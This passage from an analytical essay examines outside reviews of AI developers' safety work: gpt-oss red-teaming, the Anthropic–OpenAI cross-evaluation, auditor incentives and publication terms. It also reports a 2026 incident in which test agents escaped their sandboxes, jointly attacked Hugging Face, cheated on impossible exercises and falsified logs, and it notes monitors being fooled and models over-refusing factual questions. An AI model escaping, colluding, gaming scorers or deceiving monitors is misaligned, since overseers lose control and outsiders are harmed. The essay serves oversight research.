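The three reviewers together made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the urgent ones. The model card gives reasons for refusing the other three urgent ones.

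| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and use the best | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little improvement from repeating all the tests |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to judge whether a model is dangerous, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | The test measured something that the others did not, and dropping it would leave a major gap |
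| Estimate how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse to answer | Closed models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little about harmful ones |

The reasons are plausible, and OpenAI was probably right to keep ProtocolQA, which METR considered especially important. Reviewers can give bad or conflicting advice, so the share of recommendations a company adopts is a poor measure of how seriously it took the review. But the model card doesn't explain the other eight refusals, so readers can't judge them.

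Besides limiting the reviewers to 14 business days, OpenAI required their suggestions to concern catastrophic risk and either bring out more dangerous ability or add tests. Reviewers who follow rules like these can improve how a developer tests for a risk but can do little to change which risks it examines. For example, an outsider under the same rules could make Tern's hacking test much harder without ever mentioning the customer's administrator.

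OpenAI has also used a design that gives outsiders more freedom. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave specialists a version of each model that answers any request and let them try their own biological scenarios. The specialists then rated how much the model would help an expert or a novice. This design is closer to a pre-mortem than the gpt-oss review was, because the outsiders come up with what might go wrong.

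### Testing a competitor's models

Competitors have the computing power and expertise that most outside reviewers lack. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the filters that would have interfered relaxed. They did this although they were not on especially friendly terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month they published the results, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service.

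*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. An AI agent based on Claude played users and invented situations for each model, in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and developing spyware, and in most cases a simple request was enough. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments to a 68-year-old retired widow who had said she was worried about volatility.

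OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker against some jailbreaks, particularly questions about how people had done something harmful in the past. On factual questions, the models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept the number of false answers low but made them less useful.

It is hard to tell how many of these failures the developers already knew about, because neither company lists what was new. OpenAI writes that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic writes that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. OpenAI also mentions that Anthropic tested some unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing and the quasi-spiritual language that models sometimes drift into during very long conversations.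 A competitor can evidently think of different things to test, but Anthropic's most worrying results came from other subjects.

The exercise also shows that a skilled outsider who is unfamiliar with a model may operate it badly and conclude that it is safer than it is. Anthropic used software it had built for Claude, with a text format for tool use that was unfamiliar to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the format in about 6% of all conversations. In a test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which would normally suggest that Claude was more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

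OpenAI had similar trouble testing Claude. On one jailbreak test, an automatic grader rated Claude slightly below o3, but after reading many of the conversations, the researchers decided that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. Another test replayed conversations that people had designed to trick OpenAI's models. Claude resisted them well, but it might have done worse against conversations designed to trick Claude.

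Even methods used by the same company gave different results. Anthropic ran a second automated auditor that had to find problems without a list of scenarios. Unlike many of the other tests, it found no advantage for o3 over the Claude models. A developer that hires one outsider who uses one method could mistake a quirk of that method for a fact about its model.

Bowman and colleagues expect exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because organising them takes so much work. They think companies could help more people by publishing their tests. A small non-profit could then use a large company's methods, but a developer could also train its model to pass a published test.

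A competitor such as Anthropic could in principle have repeated the gpt-oss training, but before the release OpenAI would have had to give it the weights or a great deal of access to OpenAI's computers. After the release, anyone with enough money could try, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw the model.

### When to show reviewers the team's list

Barrett and colleagues advise listing risk pathways before seeing the developer's list. All six had read Google DeepMind's argument before they brainstormed, so their review isn't evidence of how much the advice helps, and they don't claim to have tested it.

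Indirect evidence supports having outside reviewers write their own list before they read the team's. Mechanics who saw a shortened fault tree underestimated how much was missing. Capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two groups' lists to estimate how many problems both missed, gives false reassurance when one group has read the other's list. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this design when they tested each other's models, because each mostly used tests it had already developed for its own. That may be why Anthropic covered some subjects that OpenAI's testing had not, but the two companies also differ in many other ways.

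A developer can reduce the time outsiders waste on dangers that the product can't pose by giving them facts and holding back its opinions. Tern's reviewers could start with a description of what Tern can do, who uses it and which passwords it holds, and see the team's list of risks a few days later. The description needs care, since the London clinic's diagram led both of its groups to overlook failures outside the clinic.

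### Working alone before discussion

The six reviewers did their first reading alone. Later, two of them checked separate branches of the argument's logic and criticised each other's work. The reviewers developed their risk pathways by brainstorming together, although this is one of the tasks for which they recommend individual work first.

The evidence here also comes from outside AI safety reviews. Research shows that brainstorming groups produce fewer unique ideas than people working alone, but in a safety review, one person's knowledge of monitoring software might help another see a problem. A developer can get both benefits if people write down their ideas alone before discussing them, and the writing takes only an hour or two.

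Somebody also has to keep the original notes. At the end of their project, Barrett and colleagues went back to their first doubts and found a few significant ones they had never developed. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it properly. A reviewer had noticed this in the first week or so, but the group then spent its time on other things.

### Entering early or late

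The gpt-oss review is the best evidence for starting reviews early, because OpenAI changed its training data and tests before the final experiment. For Tern, early reviewers could question the shared administrator password before a hundred customers' servers depend on it, when changing it still takes only a minute.

Early reviewers have less to examine, however. Anthropic's safety cases for hypothetical models missed gaps in monitoring that became obvious only when the team studied a real model. An early review also can't account for later changes. After SecureBio had finished testing the retrained gpt-oss, other developers released two open models that were about as capable in biology, and OpenAI had to make the comparison itself.

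Early reviewers may also become less independent. Once METR had told OpenAI how to improve its experiment, criticizing the improved version would partly have meant criticizing METR's own advice. METR still complained about the missing thresholds, but a reviewer with a weaker reputation for independence might have stopped pursuing the issue.

A developer could ask one group to comment on the plan and another to examine the finished system shortly before release. This is a suggestion rather than a finding, and two reviews would cost more than one. If the budget covers only one, the choice depends on what the developer could still change after release. An early review suits an open model, which nobody can recall. For a product like Tern, which the developer can switch off and update, a later review of the finished system may find more.

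### Answering every finding in writing

Google DeepMind could comment on a draft of Barrett and colleagues' review, but the published paper contains no point-by-point reply to their objections. Readers can't tell which objections the company accepts, which it could answer with a private document, and which it considers wrong. The reviewers recommend several rounds of challenge and response, though they completed only one.

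OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by telling METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR then checked the published study against its six urgent requests. For example, it had asked for graphs for both biology and hacking showing whether the model did better with more computing time. The model card reports that OpenAI added them for both, but METR found them for only one test. It still counted the request as met. Without an item-by-item reply, METR would have had much more trouble finding such differences or knowing which questions to ask again.

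Written answers also helped in METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report, where a request for details about one answer led the company to discover its mistake about training. Two cases can't establish how often this happens. A company can also write 22 replies and change nothing, so each answer should include something the reviewer can check. For example, Tern should write "We replaced the shared password on 3 March, and the old one no longer works" rather than "We take password security seriously", because the reviewer can try to log in with the old password.

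## Whether outsiders speak more candidly

Suppose two of Tern's engineers know that one administrator password still opens every customer's server. One writes this down in the pre-mortem, but the other leaves it out because they expect trouble from a manager who has promised a launch date. The second engineer's omission is a failure of candour, since they knew about the password.

An outside reviewer has less to fear from the project team's manager than team members do. But the developer can choose a different reviewer next time and often has some say over what the reviewer publishes.

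### Sincere and assigned dissent

People who disagree with the rest of a group often keep it to themselves. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so one challenger frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. She reaches the same conclusion in her review of the research, *Minority Influence Theory*. If this applies to AI developers, an outsider who raises a mistaken objection to Tern might still prompt the silent engineer to mention the password.

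A manager with no real dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Nemeth and her colleagues ran two experiments to test whether this works as well as real dissent, and she describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All participants favoured less than $150,000, on a scale that went above $525,000. Each then read arguments that the researchers had written in advance. Some participants found that everyone agreed with them, while others found that one person wanted a much higher award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate gave identical arguments.

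Participants who faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their initial view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment, in which groups discussed a management problem and then listed solutions. This time there were three kinds of devil's advocate. One kept their real opinion to themselves, one was known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one was known to believe it. The sincere dissenter improved both the number and quality of the solutions, while none of the devil's advocates improved either, even though the one who believed the argument had typed exactly the same words as the dissenter.

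The researchers scripted what the dissenters wrote, so these experiments show how people respond to dissent, not what makes people willing to express it. The researchers measured thoughts and solutions but did not check whether anyone reached a better decision.

Still, the results suggest a problem for exercises that assign people to find fault. Everybody in Klein's pre-mortem has to list something, which gives the silent engineer an excuse to mention the password but also lets the manager dismiss it as part of the exercise. Outside reviewers can have this problem too. If a developer has asked them to attack its safety case, its engineers may assume the reviewers would have objected to anything.

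A critic's sincerity matters less when people can check the objection for themselves. A manager may doubt that a red team really worries about passwords, but will find it hard to dispute the problem once the team has logged in. A critic who objects that a future model might hide its goals can't demonstrate this in the same way, so more depends on whether the listener believes the critic means it.

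Even a sincere outsider may change nothing. In 1587 the Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and it abolished the traditional role in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it instead invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

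### Safety staff who resigned

Several people who worked on AI safety publicly criticized their employers as they left their jobs in 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, and Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

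These resignations show that some insiders had concerns serious enough to give up their jobs over. It is much harder to tell what happened before they left. Managers may have listened to the same criticism for months and disagreed with it, in which case speaking up was possible but ineffective. Or the critics may have kept quiet until they had less to lose.

Outsiders also can't see what the employees who stayed said to their managers. Suppose forty people at Tern's developer have a serious worry and two of them resign. The public sees the two resignations but can't tell whether the other thirty-eight persuaded their managers to fix the problem or never mentioned it.

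Some evidence suggests that employees can be blunt without leaving. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. But this is an opinion about AI in general, and an employee might find it harder to announce that a model due out next week has a faulty safeguard.

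On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading developers, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who follow this advice will be freer to criticise where confidentiality agreements allow. But they will also stop learning about new problems, and each departure leaves the remaining dissenters with one fewer colleague to support them.

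A new Illinois law gives employees another way to report concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Employees can also call the state attorney general's hotline. This should help the silent engineer get past a hostile manager, although anonymity offers little protection if only two people know about the password.

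### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best experiment on candour among outside reviewers. The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily must submit an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator.

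The system had many formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They couldn't audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for filing a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a payment had paid an average of 24,000 rupees (then about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

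The researchers studied all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
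4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that still hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare both groups' reports with independent measurements.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and centrally paid |
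|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | About 85% | About 67% |
| According to the recheck | About 56% | About 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. When the ordinary auditors misreported, they were careful to make plants appear barely compliant, which attracts less attention than suspiciously clean air. For fine particles, an air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks.

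Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants the researchers assigned to it than at plants that hired it. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

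The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another. Rechecks alone would do little if auditors still won business by being lenient, and a plant could still secretly pay an assigned auditor if nobody rechecked the results.

### From factories to AI models

The experiment in Gujarat shows that working for a different company is not enough to make a reviewer candid. Nobody measured how honestly the plants' own engineers would have reported, so the results can't show that outsiders are more candid than insiders.

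The same may be true inside a reviewing organisation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency, itself an outside reviewer, in which its internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings.

The auditors in Gujarat also had an easier job than people who review AI. They had a list of pollutants with a legal limit for each, and did not have to imagine new ways a factory could cause harm. Better incentives made them measure and report known dangers properly. The same incentives might make Tern's reviewers work harder, but wouldn't give them new ideas about what could go wrong.

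Rechecking is the hardest part to copy. A second team can measure the pollution from the same chimney ten days later, but no one can measure whether the risk of a catastrophe was really "very low". Many smaller claims in a risk report are easier to check. An inspector could rerun a test, read a random sample of the agent's logs or see whether a filter is switched on. If the inspector checks each claim with a probability of 20%, a reviewer who makes up one result will usually get away with it. A reviewer who makes up twenty has only about a 1% chance of escaping every check:

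0.8^20 ≈ 0.01

The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that, in the year before the study, had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. An accurate report is less useful if it goes only to a company that is free to ignore it.

### What METR may publish

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Some other reviewers are paid. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that it had paid some private consultants to test its models, though the payment did not depend on what they found.

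The developers' goodwill still matters, because METR uses their free model access for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that stopped cooperating could disrupt much more than one review.

The terms of each review also affect what METR can tell the public. In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it. They informally understood that OpenAI would look only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of OpenAI's review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

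A developer can reasonably check that a review doesn't reveal its trade secrets, but lawyers can do that. It is less clear why communications staff need to approve the text. A reviewer who knows they will read the draft might soften a sentence before sending it, and the change would never show up as an edit.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's 2025 assessment of the company's sabotage report before publication, under a similar informal understanding. It made no changes and agreed to link to the assessment. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a reviewer could freely publish a bad verdict, because METR largely agreed with Anthropic and the company had little reason to interfere.

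By May 2026 METR had negotiated better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve its report on the risks from AI agents inside the four companies. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

However, METR lists several ways the companies, or its relationship with them, could still affect the report. Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without public notice. The companies could also remove or anonymise that information. METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were removed without a note.

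The right to withdraw silently could matter more than a right to edit. Suppose five companies join such an exercise, and one leaves after METR privately tells it that its monitoring is very poor. The public report then covers four companies and makes the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in it is true. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026, but readers would have no way to know.

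METR also held back on its own initiative. To preserve its working relationships, it objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is often good judgement, but METR describes these omissions as one effect of needing the companies' cooperation, which suggests that it might have published some of the claims about a company it didn't depend on.

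METR has been unusually candid about these limits, whereas few internal reviewers publish a list of the ways their employer might have influenced them.

An honest outsider can also mislead the public by passing on false information from the developer. METR staff admitted that their 2025 review of Anthropic's report would not have withstood a developer trying to game it. OpenAI gave METR written assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR assumed these assurances were true without checking them independently.

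### Outsiders at desks inside OpenAI

Reviewers who work inside a company can check more of its answers. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work there with the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

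Apollo has published the most detailed terms, which are a clear improvement on an informal understanding. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

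The rule about conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose one of Tern's engineers tells a reviewer that somebody switched off the agent's logs for a month. Under a rule like this, the reviewer could publish the fact only after finding the gap in the records or asking the company to confirm it, and asking could reveal that an employee had talked. The rule has a good purpose, because an employee may be mistaken and the company deserves a chance to correct the error. But it could make the engineer reluctant to mention the logs.

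Goodfire will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A reviewer hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the company. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it cares about more than money, but most reviewers will never have to make that choice.

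The table compares the terms of the four reviews whose publication rules are best known.

| Review | What the company can do to the text | What the reviewer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Withhold approval from anything that relies on private information | Publish the parts that rely on public access |
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Review it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Rely on an informal understanding that the company checks only for secrets |
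| METR on four companies, May 2026 | Remove its own private information, or withdraw silently | Publish without approval and mention redactions it considers highly relevant |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information and refuse to confirm what employees said | Explain how redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |

### Who will choose and pay the auditors

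Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, will choose their own auditors. On 3 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

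Under the Accord, the auditors are to report to an independent committee of each company's board, which might protect them from managers who dislike their findings. The companies aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement has no penalties and puts no government agency in charge of checking compliance. The government also hasn't appointed a common auditor or chosen a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

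Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that a developer could hire a firm that helped design the safeguards, or limit the audit to a few questions and let customers mistake a favourable answer for a general endorsement. Schellman sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but her objections are sound. For example, Tern's developer could pay an auditor to confirm that the logs are switched on and then advertise Tern as independently audited.

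It isn't clear whether a company can meet its December commitment with an evaluator it doesn't pay. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its four agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord.

Illinois has gone further with a law, which the governor signed in July 2026, that requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. New York's legislature had approved a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

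The Illinois rules address some of the problems in the Accord. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, and the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, these include unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law firm McDermott's account of the bill, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the results.

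| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can check the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's usual system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, which rarely looked closely |
| Gujarat's experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
| White House Accord | The company | The company, if it hires a paid auditor | No government agency has this job |
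| Illinois law | The company | The company | No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report |

Illinois has therefore kept the main feature of the system that failed in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors. A fixed fee removes the most direct pressure, but the auditor will still want next year's contract. Suppose Tern's auditor earns $2 million a year and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report in the first year won't affect that year's fee, but it could cost the auditor the other $8 million.

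A large audit firm might have more to lose from a scandal than Gujarat's small ones did, and journalists will read an audit of OpenAI more closely than one of a textile plant. But such an audit will be difficult to check, because no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, which developers must keep for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterward (DLA Piper, 2026).

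The audit also measures a developer against the law and the developer's own safety framework. If the framework omits a danger, an honest auditor could still find full compliance. This is a serious limitation of using audits in place of pre-mortems, because the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not commit developers to any process for finding new kinds of risk.

Illinois could copy Gujarat's experiment more closely by collecting the fee from each developer and assigning the auditor itself, but it would need enough qualified firms to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they only had to measure pollution. Far fewer organisations can examine an advanced AI model, and some of them already advise the developers. If Illinois happened to assign METR to OpenAI, METR would be auditing monitoring systems whose weaknesses it had recently helped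 OpenAI find.

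## What insiders and outsiders foresaw before the incidents of 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI agents took harmful action against real people or organisations in at least six incidents during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI ran the tests in one incident, Anthropic in four, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines developers' models, in one. All three organisations had considered the dangers beforehand, as had outsiders, so we can compare what they expected with what went wrong.

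### Scoring an old warning

Suppose Tern wipes a customer's database and somebody finds a year-old memo warning that "Tern might behave unpredictably on live systems". The memo would have looked just as prophetic after almost any other accident, so it is fairer to decide what counts as foresight before reading the files.

1. Did the analysis name the kind of failure, such as an agent deleting data it had no business touching?
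2. Did it name the mechanism? Under the same-fix rule, it did if a specific fix for the problem it described would also have prevented or caught the real one.
3. Did it say how likely the failure was?
4. Did anybody change anything because of it before the failure happened?

The memo about Tern might earn half a mark on the first question and nothing on the rest.

These questions don't remove hindsight entirely, because whoever applies them already knows which passages to look for. Nobody searches the same documents as carefully for warnings about problems that never happened, so the scores don't measure how many false alarms each group raised.

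The six incidents are also a small sample, and they have a lot in common. One outside company built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and one model, Claude Mythos 5, was responsible for one of those cases and for most of what happened at AISI. The list is probably incomplete too. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

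### METR's forecast

The most relevant outside forecast is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. In February and March, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how each company used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

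METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agents could finish some software projects that would take a person days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

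The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of bad behaviour, but its quality varied. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors could disable or fool them with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attacks almost immediately. METR therefore thought it would be very difficult for current models to do the same, because they reason in writing when a task is hard.

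METR's examples of overstepping included breaking out of a test environment and using security flaws to reach the internet. Its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, begun for the same project and updated since, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

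In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden data. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around this by exploiting an internal service that supplied their software packages. They reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

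Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

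Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon found a way to produce the right answer for any exercise, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR's forecast was largely right about the kind of failure. Agents facing hard tasks overstepped their limits, and large numbers of them worked together without anyone's permission. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so this wasn't quite a rogue deployment, but the agents started the message board and the attack on their own initiative. The forecast is more impressive because OpenAI began training the unreleased research model mainly responsible in May or June, after METR had finished collecting evidence. METR had assessed the companies' use of AI in general, so its warning still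 applied to a model it had never seen.

METR deserves less credit for foreseeing the mechanism. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five mistaken expectations in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, that any notes they left one another were incidental, and that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The investigators instead found agents risking failure on their own exercises to help the group. On the second-to-last day, the investigators also discovered that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their actions.

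These expectations came partly from early news of the incident, so they don't directly test METR's report. But if someone at the organisation that wrote the forecast was this surprised, the forecast probably hadn't led readers to picture hundreds of supposedly isolated agents cooperating.

The investigators' account also differs from OpenAI's on those falsified records. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but someone who read only OpenAI's account would be more reassured. METR warns that its own account is incomplete, because there was so much material that it had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it, and they were often unreliable.

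On likelihood, METR said only "plausibly", which is too vague to score.

There is also no public sign that the forecast changed how OpenAI ran these tests. METR had sent each company a private report before publishing, so OpenAI presumably knew the findings by May. METR's evidence suggested that monitoring the agents' written reasoning was likely to work. OpenAI already did this for many training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not for the tests in July. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

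### What OpenAI had foreseen

OpenAI's own engineers had also foreseen this kind of failure, and they designed the test environment to prevent unauthorised connections to the outside world, among other things. They didn't foresee how it would happen because they treated the package service as a safe substitute for the internet, and it had flaws that nobody knew about. Someone in a pre-mortem might have suggested, without knowing the particular flaw, that the agents would get out through the package service. The team could then have cut the service off from the internet.

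Both insiders and outsiders had noticed the tendency to cheat. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to a limited group in late June. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the model sometimes cheated.

In an evaluation published on 26 June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

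Anyone who read METR's evaluation would have expected Sol to cheat on ExploitGym, but would have had less reason to expect it to attack another company in the process. The evaluation also did not cover the research model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, dated 9 July 2026, rates the Sol family "High" for cybersecurity. By then, agents had been back on the internet for a day. The rating correctly reflected how dangerous the models were in the wrong hands, but in this case they attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

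Another clue came from outside OpenAI, though it wasn't a safety warning. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of the exercises might be impossible. When OpenAI checked, it found 198 of the 898 exercises that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or letting agents report that an exercise was broken, might have prevented much of the trouble. It isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI had considered this before July.

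By the time of the break-in, some OpenAI employees didn't need to imagine the failure, because they had seen an early version of it.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
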